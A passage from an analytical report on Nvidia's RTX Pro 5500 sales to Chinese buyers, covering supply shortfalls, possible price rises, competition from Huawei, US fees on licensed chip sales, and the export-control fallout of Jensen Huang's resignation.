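Some of the shortfall may be a real loss, because the RTX Pro 5500 could be the most profitable use for any wafers that Nvidia cannot turn into B300s. But this applies only to cards for which Nvidia could have found enough GDDR7, so the loss is not simply the $67 billion difference between the 6 million cards ordered and the 60,000 it could supply.

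Nvidia may still make many of the sales later. A company that still needs the cards in 2028 may buy them then, or a newer Nvidia product instead. But the longer it waits, the more likely a Chinese supplier is to win the order or a government is to block it.

Nvidia could also earn more from the same number of cards by raising the price. A 10% increase on 700,000 cards would bring in another $0.8 billion. The price of the older RTX Pro 6000D has reportedly doubled, which suggests that some buyers would pay the increase. Nvidia could raise the price for all customers and still charge them the same amount. Kress said in August that price increases on Nvidia's products would take effect early in fiscal 2028 to cover the cost of memory.

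### Will Nvidia lose its Chinese customers?

In the autumn of 2025, Nvidia had permission to sell the H20 in China, but the large orders it expected never came, and it sold only about $50 million worth that quarter. VectorShift, a site that summarizes earnings calls, reports that Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Those sales were a tiny fraction of China's market for data-center compute, which Huang estimated at the time was worth about $50 billion a year.

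The same could happen to the RTX Pro 5500. If buyers receive few cards in 2027 while Huawei's output grows, they may adapt their services to Huawei's chips and withdraw their requests. Most apparently have not signed contracts, so they could withdraw easily.

The orders are the best evidence that these companies still rely on Nvidia. After a year of pressure from Beijing to use Chinese chips, the companies asked for 6 million Nvidia cards within weeks of a signal that they could buy them. That is hard to explain if Chinese chips were already good and plentiful enough.

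Chinese AI developers also have a reason to keep working with Nvidia's software, whether or not they can buy this card. In August Kress listed Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and three other Chinese model families among those that run on Nvidia's hardware. Chinese companies release many of these models for anyone to download, and most foreign users run them on Nvidia chips. A developer that dropped support for Nvidia would lose many of those users.

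But a company can support Nvidia chips for its foreign users and still buy Huawei chips for its own chatbots. It could also train a model on rented Nvidia computers abroad and run it on Chinese chips at home. Nvidia would then keep the developers but lose most sales of inference chips in China, the market the RTX Pro 5500 serves.

The orders are good evidence of what Chinese companies wanted in late 2026, but only weak evidence of what they will want in 2028. Companies that ordered Nvidia cards can also order Huawei chips, and it would be sensible for those worried about shortages to do both.

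Nvidia will probably lose some inference customers because of the shortage, but it has lost far more business because of US and Chinese government policy. It had lost almost all of its data-center chip sales in China before the RTX Pro 5500 existed. If China receives only 700,000 cards by the end of 2027, buyers will have to find most of their computing power elsewhere, and some will not return to Nvidia.

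Nvidia may have more to lose from restrictions on Chinese companies' data centers abroad, such as the draft US rules for Chinese cloud providers that EconoTimes reported in November. While supply is short, though, Nvidia could sell most of the chips meant for those data centers to other buyers, so the loss would become serious only once demand elsewhere weakened.

### The fee on licensed sales

The US government takes a share of some Nvidia sales to China, but almost certainly not of RTX Pro 5500 sales. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. For the H200, the government instead collects a 25% duty when the chips enter the United States.

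The US government has a legal reason to collect the money as an import duty. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a direct charge on chips leaving for China would be vulnerable in court. Critics regard the import duty as a way around the ban. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Nvidia and the Trump administration of violating the Constitution (Shilov, 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*).

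The RTX Pro 5500 needs no licence, so the government has no approval to grant in return for a payment. Nvidia can also ship the cards from factories in Asia to China without bringing them into the United States. A 25% charge would come to $2,850 per card, or about $2 billion on 700,000 cards.

If the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the RTX Pro 5500, it could demand a payment similar to the H200 duty as a condition. A successful legal challenge to that duty would affect the RTX Pro 5500 only indirectly. H200s might become cheaper for Chinese buyers, which would make the RTX Pro 5500 less attractive, or the US government might lose interest in licensing H200s, which would give those buyers more reason to choose the RTX Pro 5500.

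### Huang's resignation

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, a few days after admitting to an affair. News reports identified the woman as an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, and said the US government believes she spied for China, according to *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Kress became interim chief executive. On 17 November, board chair Harvey Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

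The resignation is unlikely to change how many RTX Pro 5500s Nvidia can make in 2027. Kress described the weeks around it as "business as usual", and Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Kerravala says TSMC's leaders visited Nvidia's offices that week.

Lawmakers are investigating former Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to an alleged spy, which could still affect whether the company is allowed to sell the cards. Huang was the best-known opponent of chip export controls and had travelled to China with President Trump in May. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, said the affair "shines a whole new light" on Huang's arguments and wanted to know whether chips had been diverted to China. Nvidia will find it harder to persuade Congress that sales to ByteDance and Alibaba are harmless during the investigation.

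The Commerce Department is under pressure too. Senator Tim Scott asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify on 10 December about the department's role. Officials who have to defend their record on Nvidia in public may be less willing to let a very large order proceed just because the card falls slightly below the limits.

Nvidia may also become more cautious. 财联社 reported that on 17 November the company announced a board committee of independent directors, outside advisers and lawyers to oversee national security and export controls. The committee could reasonably question whether Nvidia should sell millions of workstation cards to companies that plan to put them in data centers, even if current rules allow it.
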